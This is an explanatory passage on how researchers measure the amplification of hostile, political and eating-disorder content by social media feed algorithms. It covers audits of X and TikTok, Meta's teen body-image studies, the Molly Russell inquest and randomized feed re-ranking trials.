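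When the researchers calculated the ratio for each politician separately, they found no link between ratio and party. Both results can be true because a party's ratio also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians who reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, and the ranking doubles each one's reach to 200. If both still reach the same people, the party's ratio is 100 percent. If they reach two separate groups of 200, the party reaches 400 people and its ratio is 300 percent, although each politician's ratio is still 100 percent.

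These ratios don't measure harm, because the researchers did not rate what the tweets said. A legislator's tweet might announce a new bus route or insult an opponent. The ratios probably understate the effect of ranking, since people in the holdout group still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had shared.

### Accounts run by software

Outside researchers have no holdout group, and recruiting people is expensive. Many instead use "sock puppets", test accounts that software operates as a person would. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used 14 fictional American characters, based on census data and a survey of political views, with 80 X accounts each. The language model GPT-4o played the characters, choosing for each post whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

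For 24 days starting with the November 2024 US election, the accounts browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, and saw more than 200,000 posts. A post counted as polarizing if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Difference in For You (points) | Ratio, all accounts | Ratio, left-leaning accounts | Ratio, right-leaning accounts |
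|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +1.5 | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +4.5 | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +5.4 | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +3.5 | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −0.4 | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Could be due to chance.

Toxic posts had the highest ratio between the ranked and chronological feeds, but political posts had the largest difference because they were already so common. The average for toxic posts combines a sharp increase for left-leaning accounts with no clear effect for right-leaning ones.

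The 32 percent for polarizing posts, measured with test accounts, is close to the 36 percent for hostile tweets in the audit with real users. The match is partly luck, because the two audits used different definitions and took place 21 months apart, but both at least found effects in the same direction.

On TikTok, the algorithm chooses nearly everything on the main feed, so a list of posts from followed accounts is a less natural baseline. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) instead compared accounts with opposite politics. Nature published the paper in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended over six days. Republican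 accounts got about 11.8 percent more videos matching their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more videos matching the opposing side than Republican accounts did. Videos attacking a party accounted for most of the imbalance.

This design measures unequal treatment, not amplification. If TikTok doubled the number of partisan attacks for both kinds of account, the gap between them would not show the increase. The gap also doesn't prove that TikTok set out to favor one party. The researchers found that differences in likes, views, shares, comments and followers did not explain the gap, but Republican and Democratic videos could differ in other ways that affect ranking.

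Test accounts have one clear advantage over real users, which is that researchers decide an account's politics before it sees any posts, whereas a real user's politics may already reflect years of recommendations. But the accounts don't behave like people. X's model predicts whether a user will linger on a post, but Morosini and colleagues' accounts stayed on each post for as long as GPT-4o took to choose an action. The instructions also encouraged GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five, and every account was new.

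Other test accounts are cruder, such as the bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), which watched about 500 videos a day and simulated an interest only in gaming, food or both. Such accounts can show how TikTok responds to a narrow interest, but few people have feeds like theirs. Platforms also try to block test accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues could use only 323 of their 567 test runs, partly because TikTok had shut down some of the accounts. They had to stop after November 11, 2024, when TikTok stepped up its detection of bots.

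### How the baseline changes the answer

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected and only 14 times in the ranked ones. Accounts that post shopping deals were also among the most common in the chronological feeds. Part of the measured increase in anger may therefore come from the ranked feed having fewer dry headlines and shopping deals.

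The first example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the woman follows a news agency that posts 80 times a day, with 4 hostile posts, and 20 friends who each post once a day, with 4 hostile posts between them. Her chronological feed is then 8 percent hostile. A baseline that took one post from each account would have 20 posts from friends and one from the agency, and about 19 percent of them would be hostile. Her ranked feed, at 12 percent, is more hostile than the first baseline but less hostile than the second.

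| Baseline | Hostile share of baseline | Hostile share of ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 8% | 12% | +50% |
| One post per followed account | 19% | 12% | −38% |

The same ranking amplifies hostility relative to one baseline and reduces it relative to the other, and neither baseline is the correct one. The chronological baseline shows what would change if she switched to the Following tab, which is a real choice on X. There is no natural feed, so the comparison can't show how much hostility the ranking adds to one.

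A chronological feed depends on whom a user follows, and the ranking may have influenced that. If she found an angry commentator through the ranked feed and followed him, his posts appear in both feeds, and the comparison counts them as her own choice. Writers may also have learned to post whatever the ranking promotes. Both effects would make amplification look smaller than it is.

Finally, For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with Following measures the combined effect of adding those posts and changing the order. Researchers could separate the two effects by looking only at For You posts from accounts the user follows.

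A more targeted comparison changes one part of the ranking and keeps the pool of posts the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) does this in a simulation based on the code Twitter published in 2023. The aim was to reduce the advantage of posts that link to unreliable websites. Changing the weights on likes, replies and other actions barely helped, and sometimes made things worse. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked much better.

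Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as signs of thought, since writing one takes effort. But people also write replies in anger, and in the earlier example predicted replies put the jibe above the garden photo. A rule that reduces misinformation might therefore increase hostility. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how users would react to the new feed.

Audits also go out of date. Neither audit of X measured the feed people see now. X released new code in January 2026, and the weights it published in August reduced the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.

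### What if the user had acted differently?

An Instagram user who sees only dog videos might be stuck in a rut the algorithm created, or might just love dogs and ignore everything else, and the feed would look the same either way. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proposes asking how the recommendations would change if the user had acted differently or the system had learned from different data. To calculate such a counterfactual metric, a researcher decides which changes to allow, records what the system would recommend after each one, and summarizes the results.

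One of these metrics is reachability:

reachability of a video = the highest chance that the system recommends it, across all allowed changes to the user's history

Suppose a teenager whose feed is full of dieting videos would rather see swimming videos. A particular swimming video has a 1 percent chance of being recommended next. The researcher allows up to five changes to her ratings of past videos, and the most effective changes raise that chance to 30 percent, which is the video's reachability. If no five changes could raise the chance above 2 percent, she would have little control over her feed.

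Even with high reachability, she may not find the way out, because she may never guess which five changes work. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead average the chance over random changes, which would be closer to what happens when someone tries things without a plan.

A second metric, stability, measures how much one user's recommendations can change when a limited number of other users behave differently. In an unstable system, a small organized group could change what strangers see.

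Companies can calculate these metrics exactly by running the system many times with altered data. Outsiders usually can't, but they can approximate the metrics with test accounts. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak gave simulated YouTube users starting histories in which 0, 25 or 50 percent of the videos were harmful, then had them choose from YouTube's recommendations for 30 rounds. Some chose from the original list, and others from a list with the harmful videos moved to the bottom. In one comparison, the harmful share of YouTube's recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points for the first group and fell by 0.9 points for the second. The second group's choices had slightly changed what YouTube recommended next.

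Morosini and colleagues kept each character's behavior the same but gave some of its accounts a different age, a name suggesting a different gender, or a different location. Averaged over all 14 characters, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the effects varied between characters by more than chance would explain, and the same change could increase one type of post for one character and reduce it for another. Because each version of a character had only 20 accounts, the researchers regard these results as exploratory and do not rely on the estimate for any single character.

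## How exposure concentrates on vulnerable users

Prevalence and amplification are usually averages across a whole platform or group of test users, so they barely change when a feed is harmless for most people but shows a few the same upsetting subject dozens of times a day. Researchers have to examine individual users' feeds to find those few.

### From one person's share to the upper tail

The basic per-user measure is a share:

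user's share = that user's views of the content ÷ all of that user's views

Once researchers have this share for many users, they can look at the users with the highest shares. They might report the 99th percentile, which only 1 percent of users exceed, or the proportion of users above some threshold. They can also compare the average share in subgroups, such as people with and without an eating disorder.

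Figures in *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) show why the choice matters. The researchers asked 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders, aged 16 to 38, to download their own TikTok data, and used hashtags to find the videos that promoted eating disorders. Each summary below describes the same month of those 42 feeds.

| Summary | Videos promoting eating disorders |
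|---|---|
| All views pooled | 0.7% |
| Average of the 42 users' shares | 1.2% |
| Median user's share | 0.3% |
| Highest user's share | 20.2% |

The pooled figure is lower than the average of the shares because pooling gives little weight to people who watch few videos, and the person with the highest share, 20.2 percent, was one of them. No participant received more than 157 of these videos, so that person received at most about 780 videos in total, compared with an average of 5,871 per participant. The worst-affected people can therefore differ depending on whether exposure is measured by the number of harmful videos or by their share of the feed, so both are worth reporting.

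Counting viewers also misses repeated exposure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) criticized Facebook for ranking its most widely seen posts and websites by number of viewers, which counts someone who saw a website once in three months the same as someone who saw it repeatedly.

Tail measures need many posts per user. Suppose exactly 5 percent of everyone's feed is about dieting, and researchers look at 20 posts from each user. By luck alone, about 7.5 percent of users will have three or more dieting posts among their 20, so their feeds will seem to be at least 15 percent dieting. With 500 posts per user, luck would almost never make a feed seem to have that much dieting content.

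### Instagram teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) revealed the study. Instagram's earlier survey, BEEF, had relied mostly on what people remembered. For this study, the researchers also manually sampled what the teenagers had seen on Instagram over three months. They compared the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies with the rest.

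The researchers' "eating disorder adjacent" category covered posts that prominently displayed someone's chest, buttocks or thighs, posts with explicit judgments about body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules don't ban this material. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that all the teenagers viewed the same number of posts.

| Group | Share of views | Such posts per day, at 300 posts a day |
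|---|---|---|
| Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | 10.5% | 32 |
| Other teenagers (926) | 3.3% | 10 |
| Everyone (1,149) | 4.7% | 14 |

The pooled average is (223 × 10.5 + 926 × 3.3) ÷ 1,149, or 4.7 percent, less than half the first group's 10.5 percent. That group made up 19 percent of the sample but, on the same assumption, accounted for 43 percent of the views of these posts.

The smaller the vulnerable group, the less its exposure affects the average. If vulnerable teenagers were 1 percent of a platform's users, with exposure at 10.5 percent of their feeds and 3.3 percent of everyone else's, the pooled figure would be 3.4 percent. Doubling the teenagers' exposure to 21 percent would raise the pooled figure to only 3.5 percent.

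Is the gap between the two groups real? That depends partly on how many posts the researchers sampled, which Reuters did not report. With 500 independent posts from each group, for example, the difference of 7.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 100 from each, the margin would be 7.0 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Posts from one user are also not independent, since a girl with one weigh-in video in her feed probably has others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

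design effect = 1 + (posts per user − 1) × similarity of posts from the same user

Similarity is 0 if two posts from one user are no more alike than posts from two strangers, and 1 if all of a user's posts fall into the same category. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With 500 posts per group and a similarity of 0.2, the first group's margin would widen only from 2.7 to 3.0 points if its posts came evenly from all 223 teenagers. If each group's posts came from just 50 teenagers, ten each, the design effect would be 2.8 and the margin on the difference would be 5.2 points. There would still be a gap between the groups, but the true difference could be as small as 2 points.

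A group average also doesn't show how much the most exposed teenagers saw. All 223 may have had feeds that were roughly 10 percent eating-disorder-adjacent content, or twenty of them may have seen little else.

The category is also broad. A photo of a woman in a bikini could count as much as a post that encourages starvation, so the 10.5 percent doesn't measure how severe the posts were. The researchers still found them disturbing enough to put a warning on the report for their colleagues. One example was a drawing of a crying figure with the words "how could I ever compare".

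Content that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behavior, harm and cruelty, or suffering made up 27 percent of what the first group saw, compared with 13.6 percent for peers who hadn't reported negative feelings.

Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers called this "not necessarily surprising", because Meta had built those tools to find rule violations and had only recently started building one for this material. If Meta had used the old tools to measure exposure, and they had missed the same proportion for both groups, the 27 percent would have come out as 0.4 percent and the 13.6 percent as 0.2 percent.

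### Appearance comparison on Explore

In 2021, Meta had already looked at the users most exposed to "negative appearance comparison" content, posts that tend to make people feel worse about their body or looks. *Social Media Industrial Scale Harms* (Haidt, Rausch and Aslam, 2024) reproduces passages about this research from the complaint in Abraham v. Meta. The plaintiffs chose these passages, which are probably among the most damaging to Meta.

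The research covered Explore, a page where Instagram recommends posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Among the 10 percent of teenagers who consumed the most appearance-comparison content, such posts made up 57 percent of Explore recommendations, and 71 percent among the girls in that group. Because the group was selected for heavy consumption, these shares don't describe a typical teenager, but they do show how high exposure gets among the heaviest consumers.

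Meta's researchers also compared Explore with each person's main feed. For 17 percent of people, the share of these posts was at least 20 percentage points higher on Explore (for example, 35 percent rather than 15 percent). The researchers thought the algorithms might be increasing exposure "beyond the preferences that people have indicated". That inference is reasonable if the accounts people follow show what they want to see, but it is weaker for people who follow friends out of politeness and use Explore to find the fashion posts they want.

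The complaint also gives the share of users above a given level of exposure, a measure a company can track over time. It says Meta's research found that 75 percent of American teenage girls saw 10 percent or more problematic content, and that about 70 percent might be seeing "too much" of the sensitive content associated with more negative appearance comparison. By that standard, most teenage girls had heavy exposure, and a smaller group had extreme exposure.

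A proportion like this can mislead if a company reports nothing else. With a threshold of 10 percent, reducing one girl's share from 12 to 8 percent improves the proportion, but reducing another's from 70 to 35 percent doesn't change it. Staff with a target to meet would therefore have a reason to focus on users just above the threshold. The research also found only a correlation between exposure and comparison, so 10 percent is not known to be a safe level.

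The later study's 10.5 percent isn't comparable with this 10 percent, because the studies used different categories and a group average can include many people well above or below it.

### Molly Russell's six months on Instagram

A British inquest examined the effect of cumulative exposure on Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. The Independent's *Molly Russell* reports that she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them related to depression, self-harm or suicide. That is 13 percent, or an average of 11 to 12 posts a day.

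These were posts she had acted on, so the share of her whole Instagram feed that dealt with these subjects could have been higher or lower than 13 percent. In Leigh Day's *A family's battle against the tech giants*, the family's lawyer recalls that Pinterest disclosed what Molly had seen, including images she had only paused on. Meta's first disclosure covered what she had saved, liked or shared, and the company held back more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest.

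At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, testified that the vast majority of the posts shown were safe, but conceded that two had broken Instagram's rules. Navin Venugopal, an independent expert, disagreed that the material was safe and said it would have made Russell feel more hopeless. A count of rule violations would have recorded only two of the posts they were discussing.

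Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) quotes the coroner, Andrew Walker, who found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of them "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". A six-month average can't detect a binge, because 12 posts a day for 175 days and 100 posts on each of 21 evenings both total 2,100. A measure of cumulative exposure should therefore include a figure such as the largest number of such posts a user saw in any one hour.

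It is hard to say how much of this came from recommendations. Campaign Asia reported police evidence that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to Molly, 34 of which had sad or depressive content. These figures don't show how many posts she saw from those accounts, and Walker noted that she had also subscribed to some sites herself.

Walker concluded that the material had probably affected Molly's mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", when she already had a depressive illness. An inquest can examine one feed far more closely than a survey can. But nobody could observe how Molly would have fared with a different feed, and a single case can't show how often such exposure does serious harm.

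### Did the posts come first?

Meta's researchers wrote of the Instagram study, "It is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings." Teenagers who already disliked their bodies might have sought out the posts. The study also grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so the 223 were not necessarily vulnerable beforehand. A third factor could also explain the link. If girls both see more posts about bodies and feel worse about their own, a comparison that mixes girls and boys will show a link even if the posts have no effect.

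Experiments can test one direction of causation, whether such posts make people feel worse about their bodies. In *#ForYou?*, a randomized experiment published in 2024, researchers showed some women pro-anorexia videos from TikTok. The videos significantly reduced the women's satisfaction with their bodies, The Independent reported. This makes it more plausible that the posts contributed to the teenagers' feelings, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that the milder posts in Meta's category would have the same effect.

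Meta's 2021 research followed people who had "amplified exposure" to appearance-comparison posts on Explore on April 10. A week later they were consuming 10.8 percent more of these posts than in mid-March, while other people were consuming 5.7 percent less, a gap of 16.5 points. Four weeks after that the gap was still 10.2 points. This timing suggests that recommendations may have led people to consume more of these posts. But a girl who starts a diet in early April will watch more diet posts and get more of them on Explore at the same time, and her interest may then fade for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

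Studies of people with eating disorders have also given mixed results. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared a month of videos delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. TikTok delivered 335 percent more dieting videos to the first group and 4,343 percent more "toxic" videos, which resemble pro-anorexia material. The second figure is so large partly because people without eating disorders see almost no toxic videos. Users whose feeds were more skewed toward dieting and toxic videos had more severe symptoms. The 2026 study found no such link among its 42 participants, but it had only a 50 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3.

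People who seek out a subject can also be shown harmful content about it that they weren't looking for. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. They had looked for content about wellbeing and recovery, and said they were drawn into cycles of weight-loss and beauty posts. The TikTok data from 2026 are consistent with this. Participants who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for how much they watched. In a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained something that reinforced eating disorders, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures.

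The *Social Media Community Report* (2026) from NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, compares respondents who said social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviors with those who said it had not. The two groups spent nearly the same amount of time online, but the first group was twice as likely to say that body-focused content was hard to avoid even when they tried. People who have had a bad reaction to such posts may also notice and remember them more, so these self-reports are weaker evidence of exposure than a viewing log.

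Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the Instagram study for Reuters, called its method robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searches. That counts against deliberate searching as the main explanation. Causation could still run both ways if an unhappy teenager lingers on a post, the ranking system shows more like it, and the extra posts make the unhappiness worse.

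The exposure figures show that the teenagers who felt worst were seeing the most of this material, whatever the cause. The direction of causation matters more for predicting how much better teenagers would feel if they saw fewer such posts.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study proved the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram. The company had answered earlier leaks differently. In Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), it objected to press coverage of the 14 percent of American boys who said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, because 50 percent had said it made them feel better. Both figures can be accurate, but the benefit to some boys doesn't reduce the harm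 to others.

The halving is likewise a total, so its effect on the most exposed teenagers depends on whose exposure fell. Suppose eating disorder adjacent posts were halved too, from 4.7 to 2.35 percent of all views in the study's sample. If exposure halved for everyone, the 223 teenagers would go from 10.5 percent to about 5 percent, still more than the 3.3 percent the other teenagers saw before. But the average would also halve if the other teenagers went from 3.3 to 0.4 percent and nothing changed for the 223. Meta could find out which happened by repeating the study with the same two groups.

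## Experiments that re-rank feeds and measure attitudes

Meta's body-image study couldn't show whether the posts made teenagers feel worse or whether unhappy teenagers sought them out. Studies of political hostility have the same problem, because people who dislike the other party may choose to follow angrier accounts. Randomized trials can separate the two explanations by changing some users' feeds and leaving a control group's alone.

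Most of these trials measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which Americans rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some researchers report only the rating of the other party, while others report the gap between the two ratings. If a Democrat gives Democrats 70 and Republicans 30, the gap is 40. It can narrow to 38 because she warms to Republicans or because she cools toward Democrats, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean warmer feelings toward the other party.

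### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Iyer (2023) summarizes most of them in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another, which removed political ads. The table shows what each change did on Facebook.

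| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 3 months | Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds | None detected |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| A third less content from like-minded friends, groups and pages | 3 months | Less uncivil content and misinformation | None detected |
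| No political ads | 6 weeks | No political ads | None detected |

These trials were large. The one that removed reshared posts from feeds involved 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). But its participants were unusual, since only 1.3 percent of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

The chronological feed made the content people saw on Facebook more civil but less reliable, so its effects on attitudes may have partly canceled out. Participants also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. Their friends still had ranked feeds, so participants could still see posts that the ranking had promoted if their friends shared them.

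Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later argued in a letter to Science, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that the study of the chronological feed had not accounted for temporary changes to Facebook's ranking. Its control group had seen less misinformation than usual, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from it. Facebook made 63 of these "break glass" changes at the start of November 2020 to push down unreliable sources of election news, Courthouse News reported. The experiments ran from September 24 to December 23, and Facebook did not go back to its previous practice until March 2021, according to University College Dublin.

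Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the emergency changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 percent. As a rough check, suppose the changes cut the control group's exposure to untrustworthy sources by 24 percent throughout the study. The chronological feed would then have had about 27 percent more of this content than Facebook's normal ranking, rather than 67 percent more (1.67 × 0.76 = 1.27). A cut of 40 percent would have removed the difference. The letter is about misinformation, but the same problem affects the polarization result. If the control group's feed was less polarizing than usual, any benefit of the chronological feed would have been harder to see.

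Critics also questioned the project's independence. Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda". Outsiders who want to choose their own research questions need a way to change feeds without Meta's help.

### Changing a feed from inside the browser

When someone opens X in a web browser, X's server sends a batch of posts. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before it appears on screen and send the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where a model scores each one. The server returns the posts in a new order, which might move a political jibe from second place to fortieth, and the feed still looks ordinary to the user. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to running trials this way.

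The extra steps take time, and a slow feed could change people's behavior by itself. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the largest of these trials, Stray and colleagues therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server and returned them in their original order after the same half-second delay. They also introduced the delay gradually over two weeks so new participants would not notice a sudden slowdown and remove the extension.

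The method can reorder only what the platform has already sent, typically a few dozen posts out of the thousands it could have chosen. To show people other posts, researchers have to insert them from their own collection. Stray and colleagues' extension also left ads and posts without text where they were, so an angry video with no caption kept its place.

### Ten days on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. *Science* published it in 2025.

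A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for partisan violence, that Jia and colleagues had turned into a rating scale. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6 percent of participants' feeds at the start.

For the first three days, the extension only recorded what people saw. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, with a separate control group for each. The added posts came from other participants' feeds. The extension also inserted short survey questions between posts, so participants could report their feelings as they scrolled.

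| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling (0 to 100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the trial (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

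The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.1-degree increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the trial, which suggests they were short-lived. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted.

Feelings moved by roughly the same amount whether hostile posts were removed or added, even though removal changed the feed much more. Removing 91 percent of hostile posts would take their share of the feed from 10.6 percent to about 1 percent, while adding 23 percent more would raise it only to about 13 percent. The intervals are so wide that the similarity in effects may be chance. It may also arise because the added posts all matched the participant's own politics, whereas the removed posts came from both sides. A Democrat may react differently to an attack on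 Republicans than to an attack on Democrats.

About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The trial found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to rule out an effect. The group shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, about twice the 0.52 percent in its control group, and even that difference could have been due to chance.

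### Switching X's ranking on and off

Researchers can compare X's ranked feed with its chronological one without an extension, because users can switch between them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

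The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00* | 0.00* |

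*Could be due to chance.

Each comparison is between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Switching the ranking on moved opinions about current issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. A lack of participants can't explain the difference, since the comparison that showed no effect had three times as many people.

Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is which accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 percent fewer by news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use still follows the accounts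 it led them to, so their feed and opinions may change little.

But the ranked feed may also influence people more easily if they had chosen the chronological one. These people were older, more often white and more often college-educated than the others. The difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control over what one reads.

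The findings also depend on what X's ranking was promoting in 2023. An earlier trial, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), likewise found less news in the ranked feed, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Restricting people to one feed for a week changed their behavior but had little effect on their perceptions of the platform.

A political shift to the right or left is not in itself a harm, but people may object that a company's ranking can change users' opinions on a war without their knowing. The trial found no effect on affective polarization in either direction.

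### Six months and five rankers

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five new ranking methods on desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Outside researchers designed three of them for a competition, and the organizers chose the other two, which used Perspective scores. The main sample was 9,386 people who kept the study's browser extension for at least a week.

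| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience | Minutes per day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015* | −0.025* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | −0.016* | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | +0.36 |
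| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should find valuable | −0.011* | −0.010* | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19* |
| **All five together** | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **+0.32** |

*Could be due to chance. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations.

A post that defies stereotypes might report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval relied on a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would think of a post, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions.

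The polarization index combines the thermometer gap with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. It fell by about 0.03 standard deviations across the five rankers. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by 1.5 degrees, though on its own this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimates suggest that participants became a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own, but neither change is statistically significant.

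Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is therefore not directly comparable with this 1.5, although Stray and colleagues set the two side by side. The 2.1 is the change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is the change in a gap that also shrinks when people like their own party less.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on four questions from the Neely index. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. News can be depressing, and these rankers also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team never really tested the rankers on users beforehand, as a company would.

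The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. It also found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy between the parties or knowledge of the news.

Time on X rose by about 11 percent, while time on Facebook fell by about 7 percent. A company can't assume that its current ranking holds people's attention as well as possible, or that a less divisive ranking must lose it business.

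### A Bluesky feed that limits extreme users

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this to test three complete ranking algorithms on 2,000 American users during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They wrote the code for all three, so an undisclosed change by the company, like Facebook's in 2020, couldn't distort the comparison.

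One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and a second, chronological feed showed the newest posts first. The third, "diversified extremity", limited the influence of the few users who post the most extreme material. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that before the election, the engagement-based feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. After the election, it showed 57.3 percent more political posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

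People with the engagement-based feed came to believe that users in their network disliked the other party more strongly. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests they saw toxic posts draw angry replies and concluded that most people disapproved. The feed did not significantly change what participants themselves posted, liked or shared.

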